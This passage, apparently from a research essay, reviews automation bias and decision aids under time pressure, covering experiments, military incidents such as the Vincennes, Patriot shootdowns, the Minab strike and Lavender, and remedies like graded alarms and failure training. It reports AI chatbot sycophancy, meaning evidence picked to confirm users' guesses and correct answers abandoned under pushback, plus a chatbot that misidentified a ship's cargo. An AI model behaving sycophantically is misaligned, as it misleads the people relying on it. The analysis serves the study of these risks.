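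Without a time limit, people who read these justifications nonetheless did better, on average, both at switching to correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. Perhaps the arguments for wrong verdicts were often strained, and readers had time to notice. Both benefits disappeared when people had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. They took 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the limit required. The evidence that time pressure removed the benefits is tentative, because in the paper's statistical models it predicted lower accuracy but did not predict either kind of reliance.

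*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Researchers have only begun to study this in doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies mostly assessed whether a model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations influenced doctors.

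### Misleading without a false statement

A chatbot's answer can depend on what the user has just told it, whereas a fuel gauge gives the same reading whatever the pilot believes. Models tend to agree with users, which is known as sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

A rational person who sees new evidence multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the evidence comes from the world, repeating this moves the person's beliefs towards the truth. If a chatbot instead selects evidence to fit a hypothesis the person has said they favour, a person who takes the evidence to be independent will update in the same way. Batista and Griffiths prove that the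 average belief across many such people does not change, because each person's evidence came from their own guess. But each person becomes more confident in that guess.

For example, an officer thinks there is an even chance that an aircraft is hostile and asks an assistant for signs of hostile intent. It finds three, each twice as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. The officer doubles the odds three times and gets eight to one, or 89%. But if the assistant could have found three such signs for any aircraft, the officer's estimate should still be 50%.

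To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot what they thought the rule was and received another example. Of those who received examples from a random list, regardless of their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot chose examples to fit their guesses. Among those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing examples, only 5.9% found it, and the group's confidence rose about as much as with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. More people dropped out of the random-list group than any other, but not enough to explain the fivefold difference between it and the GPT-5.1 group.

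Prediction 6 does not cover this problem. In the condition designed to confirm people's guesses, every example obeyed the true rule, so someone who checked each one would have found nothing false. The experiment had no deadline, and it is unclear what effect one would have. A hurried officer might ask for less evidence and so be misled less, or might be less likely to ask for evidence against their first idea.

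### The case for assistants

An officer can also ask an assistant, unlike a gauge, which sensor its claim depends on or what would show it to be wrong. If the reply points to a number already on the screen, a check that would have taken two minutes may take five seconds. A cited source can also shorten the check if the officer has time to open it and it supports the claim. When the officer has only 20 seconds to decide, an unopened citation might only make the answer look more reliable.

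Questioning an assistant works less well if it changes its answers too easily. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed. In another study from that year, a user's simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief an average of 63.7% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if an answer changes when the officer says "I think that's wrong," the change is weak evidence of an error. A neutral question is a better test because it doesn't reveal what the officer hopes to hear.

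Inconsistent answers can also help reveal errors. A faulty gauge may show the same wrong number every time, but a model that is guessing may give different answers to the same question. Software could repeat the question several times in the background and warn the officer if the answers differ. This would not catch an error that the model makes every time.

The clearest advantage of an AI assistant is that it can indicate when it has no answer. Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly, so the user would have seen that the answer was missing for most of the other 96%. But people who get used to these warnings may check the remaining answers even less. Shaw and Nave suggest displaying confidence scores or signs of uncertainty, but they didn't test whether people under a deadline would act on them.

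### Do the six predictions hold for AI assistants?

Prediction 2, that following an aid more helps if the aid is good and harms if it is poor, transfers most easily to AI assistants. The evidence for harm is clearer here than in the face-matching experiment, which contained only six errors, because Shaw and Nave could make the chatbot wrong on about half of the puzzles. The assumption that an aid has a single accuracy needs to change, however. An assistant may be excellent on ship types and poor on drone images, and an update may change both, so its accuracy has to be compared with the officer's own for each kind of question and each version.

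Prediction 1, that people follow aids more when they have less time, holds better for advice already on the screen than for advice they must request. Time pressure increased reliance in the alien-medicine and tissue experiments, where the advice appeared automatically, but not in the puzzle experiment, where people had to open a chat. The effect also depends on which step the deadline shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer after seeing an AI's advice usually relied on the advice less; keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

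Prediction 3, that people miss errors mainly because of competing tasks, is too narrow for AI assistants. Shaw and Nave's participants had one puzzle at a time and, in the first experiment, no time limit, yet when they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it four times in five. They could have found the mistake only by solving the puzzle themselves, not by paying more attention to the reply. The prediction should therefore include that people miss more errors when answers take longer to check, even if they have nothing else to do.

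None of these experiments tests prediction 4, on false alarms. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant that adds a warning to every answer. People might learn to skip the warnings, as they learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

The evidence on prediction 5 is mixed. People opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot almost as often with a 30-second limit as with no limit, although consulting it must have taken much of that time. But written explanations seem to have lost their value under time pressure, as the prediction implies.

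On prediction 6, people clearly accept many plausible errors, but it is still unknown whether a deadline increases those misses more than misses of glaring errors. The deadline raised acceptance of poor recommendations in the main alien-medicine experiment, but not of wrong answers in the puzzle experiment or wrong estimates in the tissue experiment. Swaroop and colleagues could have compared plausible and glaring errors directly, since a second-best medicine passes a quick check and a wrong one fails it, but they combined the two in a single rate. Separate rates, with and without the timer, would show whether time pressure affects the less visible error more.

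None of the experiments described here combines a language model, a deadline and a command task. Shaw and Nave's second experiment has a language model and a deadline, but its participants solved puzzles. Salatino and colleagues gave Belgian cadets and officers drone scenarios with a deadline and a command task, but participants saw only a recommendation and could not question it.

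## What do military incidents show?

Unlike the experiments, real incidents involve trained crews, their own equipment and the risk of death. But they have no control group, and often no published inquiry. The older cases have official findings. Most of what is known about the 2026 cases comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and some of those sources disagree.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

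On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. Its crew was already fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

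According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew reported a descending military aircraft. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Altitude was also hard to follow, because the large screens in the ship's combat centre did not show it. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to watch a number change on a small screen.

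Kahn and colleagues present the case as harm from a bias against automation, which would make it disuse. That is hard to show, because nobody on the *Vincennes* seems to have seen that the aircraft was climbing and decided that Aegis was wrong. The crew apparently believed they were reporting what the system showed, much as Mosier's airline pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Proof that Aegis was accurate would have helped a crew that distrusted it, but this crew seems to have misread it. None of the taxonomy's categories fits well, although the design of the displays gives some grounds for calling the case abuse.

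### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with two ways of engaging a target. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 of the ten-step scale), it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three people.

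The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado, which Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), inquiries later found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

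This was a commission error if we grade by outcome, but it is less clear that the crew misused Patriot if we grade their strategy. They thought a missile was heading for their own radar, they had no friendly signal to contradict the system, and they had been trained to trust it. Whether they should have doubted it depends on how often Patriot made such mistakes, which nobody had told them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, describes the second shootdown in detail. After the loss of the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby, which let Patriot stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers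 to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot it down.

Patriot fired on the F/A-18 without anyone deciding to shoot or following a recommendation to fire. The tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to get a second look before Patriot fired. This precaution against over-reliance meant that, with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to prepare the launchers was enough to make them fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers a clear case of hindsight bias.

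The often-repeated claim that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire should not be treated as an official finding about the shootdown of either the Tornado or the F/A-18. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss said the Patriot crew had about a minute. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues quote, describes the time for decisions about ballistic missiles only as "very limited". "Veto" may also be the wrong word. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since the F/A-18 shootdown was not. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the last chance to intervene came after launch.

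### Where the crews' trust came from

In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked the Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after almost 24 hours of boredom. The laboratory's team, which included Hawley, blamed misuse, because the crews trusted the automation uncritically, and "undisciplined automation", which it defined as automating functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Parasuraman and Riley defined abuse in almost exactly the same way.

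The team traced the first problem to the second. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to prefer it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. At the same time, the Army reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley concludes that the crews in 2003 did what the Army had taught them.

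Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper that applied psychological research on automation to air defence. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". A warning on record 11 years before an accident is unusual, and it counts in favour of the research behind the theories of misuse. But the story comes from Hawley himself, and he warned of a kind of accident without saying how often to expect it, so many years without a shootdown would not have proved him wrong.

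The Army has since added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Crews also practise with scenarios like the 2003 incidents and learn how to question the system's identifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened crew training.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Patriot and Aegis can both identify tracks automatically, and both can either leave the decision to fire to a person or fire unless a person intervenes. Because the technology is similar, Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to study how much an organisation's habits matter.

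| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people, with several sailors helping to identify a track |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills | Warns that identification equipment may malfunction |
| Best-known failure | Crews trusted wrong identifications | Crew misreported correct data |

They conclude that the Army's practices favoured the system and the Navy's favoured the human, and that neither approach eliminates accidents. This is plausible, but three shootdowns are too few to show that either service's practices caused its kind of error. The incidents were also 15 years apart, and the *Vincennes* crew was using a new system while fighting another battle.

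The evidence about Navy training is also weak because it comes partly from a manual published in 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, which can't show what that crew had learned. The manual's scepticism about equipment doesn't amount to caution about firing. Under its instructions, sailors should "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and an aircraft has not sent the correct identification signal. A crew that followed this advice might shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder just as readily as a crew that trusted Patriot.

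### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, but nobody died. Both governments acknowledged friendly fire, but neither appears to have published a cause. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also describes the event as Kuwaiti friendly fire. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine reported that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible.

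New Lines Magazine points out that an F-15 looks very different from a ballistic missile on radar, so it is unclear why Patriot would confuse them. Patriot could still have been responsible, because it can hit an aircraft without mistaking it for a missile. In 2003, the missile that destroyed the F/A-18 was fired at a false track. But without knowing who fired on the F-15s, how long they had, or whether the F-15s' transponders were working, there is no basis for choosing between misuse, abuse and an error unrelated to automation.

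A US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The command did not say in that statement whether a decision aid contributed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold its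 nearly finished report until after the November elections. The Pentagon's report had apparently not appeared by early December.

Public evidence shows that the school was recognisable as a school. It stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website and that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating it from the base by 2016.

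The account of how the building became a target depends mostly on unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes to the building in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its database entry. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

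Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff select targets and plan strikes. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Maven also works with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

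Anonymous sources give two different accounts of what the software did. According to Bloomberg's September investigation, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not (recounted in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned staff to re-verify the old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency" (reported in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

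These accounts imply opposite errors. If staff took the absence of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error, which is misuse. If they ignored correct warnings, that was disuse. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program while staff expected them from another. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In Lee and See's terms, the staff in the first account would have misunderstood Maven's purpose, because they relied on it for a check that its makers had never promised.

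Erfan's article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on Maven, so his headline that the Pentagon blamed AI is too strong. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* argues that the strike was probably an old-fashioned database error, although Maven may have helped make the rush to a thousand targets possible.

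That rush is the closest the case comes to time pressure. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets at once, so this is not how long anyone had for each one, but Bloomberg's sources said staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. The school posed no threat that required a decision within minutes, and the commanders who set the pace could have slowed it.

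Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers missed. This would address the problem in Bloomberg's account. But if CNN's sources are right, staff already had warnings and didn't act on them, so another warning might do little unless someone has the time and duty to respond.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

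In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An intelligence report had stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

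According to CNN's sources, as summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

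If this account is accurate, the analyst made a commission error, and it was probably misuse. An analyst does not have to identify a ship's cargo within seconds. Officials found the mistake when they later checked the evidence, and the sources do not describe a deadline that would have prevented the analyst from checking it too.

The people who sent up the aircraft are harder to classify because they may not have known that a chatbot had produced the report's central claim. The report looked like any other intelligence report, and someone who doesn't know that an aid was involved can't adjust their trust to its accuracy. In the experiments, the person who saw the AI's advice also made the decision. Here, an analyst first put the advice into a standard format, which removed the main clue that it needed checking.

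According to CNN, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. That is a reason to suspect abuse as well as misuse. But the operation stopped before anyone boarded the ship, so at least one check worked.

### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

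The army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

The dispute is therefore about Lavender's role, not its existence. If the officers were right, the 20-second check was almost useless, because it could catch only the errors in which Lavender had marked a woman. Yet the officers did not overestimate Lavender, since they knew its approximate error rate. According to Abraham's sources, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine why it had chosen each person. On that account, the policy explains the lack of checking better than mistaken trust does.

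The experiment described earlier, in which Israeli personnel used a replica of a targeting system, found no evidence of automation bias. This does not contradict the officers' accounts, because participants considered a few hypothetical strikes and no commander had told them that a brief look was enough.

### Why incidents cannot give rates

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often people misuse decision aids. In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52% (the 95% confidence interval). More importantly, 18% is the share of engagements that went wrong, whereas a misuse rate would be the share of decisions in which crews relied on Patriot too much. The figure leaves out every occasion when Patriot misidentified an aircraft and a crew held fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports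 of such close calls in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Incidents show what share of bad outcomes followed reliance on an aid, but a commander needs to know what share of decisions that rely on the aid end badly. Suppose crews follow an aid without checking it in 900 of 1,000 decisions and check it in the other 100, and 1% of decisions in both groups end badly. Nine of the ten bad outcomes will follow unchecked reliance, and an investigator might blame the failure to check, even though checking made no difference.

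Disuse is even less likely to appear in the record. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no incident. If one had got through, the records might well have listed it as a successful enemy attack rather than as a case of disuse.

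Because of secrecy, public incidents also overrepresent wrong decisions to attack. Sinking or shooting down the wrong target leaves wreckage and often bodies, while following a wrong recommendation to hold fire may leave no trace. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship became public only because four people talked to CNN months later.

People also assign the labels after the incident, and they choose different ones for much the same facts. Schuler attributes the mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo to the chatbot, whereas The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. An Army board held the tactical director responsible for the loss of the F/A-18, but Hawley blamed the training and command climate.

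### Does abuse explain more than operators' choices?

In Hawley's explanation of the Patriot shootdowns, abuse of automation led to misuse. He blames both thin training and an automatic mode that gave operators few opportunities to influence it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. If he is right, telling operators to be more careful would leave most of the causes in place.

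The Minab case may be similar. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's investigation, the Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian-protection units by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the school before the strike. If the unpublished inquiry confirms that the military used software to produce targets faster while removing the people who check them, the case would be a clear example of abuse.

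But part of the problem there was too little automation, which abuse doesn't explain. The Decoder reports that the target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. An automatic link between the two databases might have sent the analyst's 2019 note to the people choosing targets. Leaving them unconnected was poor management, but calling it abuse of automation would stretch the term to cover almost any organisational failure.

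That flexibility is a general weakness. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find something a designer or manager could have done differently, so "abuse" can be as circular an explanation as "complacency". "Abuse" is a better explanation when someone identified the harmful practice beforehand, as Hawley did in 1992.

Organisational causes also leave much of the variation between cases unexplained. The same doctrine and training preceded both the two shootdowns in 2003 and nine successful engagements. A faulty transponder and a false radar track help explain why the two went wrong. People in the same organisation can also judge the same situation differently. In 1988, the captain of the *Sides*, a US frigate near the *Vincennes*, saw the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was not a threat, although the *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gun battle at the time.

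Abuse therefore explains why crews were likely to make a certain kind of error better than it explains why a particular crew made one. Exercises could measure its effect, because instructors know which tracks are false. The Army could present the same false tracks to similar crews with Weapon Safe on and off, and count how many they engage. It could then repeat the test with crews trained differently. The exercises would also record the errors that crews catch, which incident reports leave out.

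## What helps people judge an aid when time is short?

Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, which requires an operator's consent to each engagement, is one remedy for misuse. Any such remedy should reduce misuse more than it increases disuse, since a crew can avoid every commission error by ignoring the aid. It should also work within the seconds available, either because it takes almost no time or because people do the slow part beforehand. Most experiments on remedies address only the first requirement, and some measure misuse or disuse but not both.

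### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

A display can describe a problem and leave the response to the operator, or it can recommend a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared both kinds in a flight simulator study of 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice on the wings or the tailplane. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command" display that told them how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

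A wrong diagnosis is dangerous because the two kinds of icing require nearly opposite responses. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it, so a pilot who follows the wrong advice may make the stall worse.

Correct information helped pilots with either display. With wrong information, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports stalls in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information, apparently with the two displays combined. If those rates held on every approach, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to cause no more stalls than flying without one. An aid that was right 70% of the time would raise the stall rate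 from 30% to about 39%.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, see more of a case for command displays. They suggest using them when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and using status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. An air-defence officer may have only seconds to make a decision that could kill an airliner's passengers, so the time limit favours a command display while the severity of a mistake favours a status display. Cummings and Guerlain chose caution in a similar case when they removed the missile rankings from their prototype.

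### Showing how sure the aid is

Pilots in the icing experiment could not tell the aid's good advice from its bad. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots the aid's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence, including the recent trend.

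Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is the most promising result for hurried decisions, because the pilots were handling an urgent problem and could read the trend at a glance. In Lee and See's terms, the display improved the specificity of trust by letting pilots' trust vary from moment to moment.

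The earlier aid, which was right 98% of the time over open sea and 70% near a busy airport, shows how much this could help. Always following it gives 84% accuracy. A hurried officer who is right 80% of the time in both places on their own would reach 89% by following the aid only when its confidence was high. This would reduce misuse near the airport without adding disuse at sea.

That depends on the aid's confidence being accurate, because an aid that was equally confident in both places would give the officer no reason to treat them differently. Part of the pilots' advantage may not carry over to weapons. A pilot who sees the aircraft respond badly can try the opposite action, whereas an officer can reverse an order to fire only if the missile can still be aborted.

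### Grading the alarm

An alarm can also convey confidence by having more than one level, such as amber for weak evidence and red for strong. The alarm described earlier raises 99 true and 999 false alarms over 100,000 peacetime tracks. If 80 of the true alarms and 20 of the false ones rested on strong evidence, red alarms would be true 80% of the time and amber ones about 2% of the time. With a single level, the officer would know only that 9% of all alarms were true.

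Graded alarms are practical when time is short because seeing a colour takes no longer than hearing a tone. There is also some evidence that they help. In an experiment published by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey in 2014, people complied more with a graded alarm system than with a single-level one, and did better at both the alarm task and a competing task.

Crews would probably learn to ignore amber alarms because nearly all of them are false, but in the example 19 hostile tracks would be marked amber. Grading therefore reduces the disuse of strong warnings but may increase the disuse of weak ones. It suits crews better if they have quiet periods in which to check amber alarms.

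### Making people think before they see the advice

Several remedies are meant to stop people from accepting advice automatically. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call these cognitive forcing functions and tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. One made people answer before seeing the advice, another showed advice only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

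The analysis included 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, people with a forcing design chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations).

However, accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with either kind of design, which suggests some loss of accuracy when the AI was right. The last row of this table gives an estimate of that loss, based on the other two rows.

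| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 points on the other three-quarters, so these nearly cancelled out. The estimate is rough because the published averages come from separate statistical models. If it is about right, the designs reduced misuse partly by increasing disuse. They would still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

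The three designs take very different amounts of time. Participants spent about 15 minutes on 26 meals and some questionnaires, or at most 35 seconds per meal on average, so a 30-second wait was a large addition. It would take up all the time available for many command decisions. Clicking a button takes a moment, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so there is no evidence that the long wait was worth the extra time. Answering first takes as long as forming an opinion, which an officer may have to do anyway. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments suggest that seeing advice after making one's own judgement can help under time pressure.

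Designs that force people to think also seem to help most those who already like thinking. Among participants who enjoyed mentally demanding activities, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with these designs. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. People who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which design is safest.

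Later tests have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations, which leave some of the thinking to the user, reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one of 264 people finding shortest paths and one of 210 people correcting text. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that partial solutions reduce this over-reliance less than complete ones do. It also describes an experiment where three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

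Even a complete explanation doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Training takes hours, but people can do it before the emergency. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During an hour of practice, about half of them also experienced two faults that the aid missed.

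The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally misdiagnosed a third.

| Students who made the error | Warned only | Warned and saw failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little, but the first group apparently learned almost as much from one real failure as the second had learned from the training. Practising with failures therefore helps most with the first real failure, which in air defence could be the only one that matters.

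The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. They had learned to doubt the aid's silence but not its recommendations. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults while the aid was silent. Trainers would therefore need to include each kind of failure they want a crew to catch.

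About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so more time to look might not have helped them. The others had checked too little. On the nine faults before the first miss, the students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who did not catch it.

It is less clear whether failure training increases disuse. The trained students opened about a third more readings per minute while the aid was silent, which takes attention from other work, but Bahner and colleagues do not report whether the students rejected good diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures influenced people's later behaviour more strongly than its successes did. A crew that practises mainly with failures might therefore come to distrust a good aid. Instructors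 could reduce that risk by including many correct recommendations and marking crews down for rejecting them as well as for accepting wrong ones.

### Giving a task back to the operator

Another way to counter complacency is to return an automated task to the operator for a while. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with people who flew a simulator while automation monitored the engines. Some took over the monitoring for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Ten minutes is far too long for this during an attack, but operators could easily do it on a quiet watch.

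Adaptive automation takes over tasks when it estimates that a person is overloaded and returns them when the load falls. These transfers can cause trouble if the operator is busy or doesn't notice them. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied them at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four Army aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once, in four ten-minute sessions. In two sessions the automation transferred tasks by itself, and in the other two it only suggested transfers. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a transfer.

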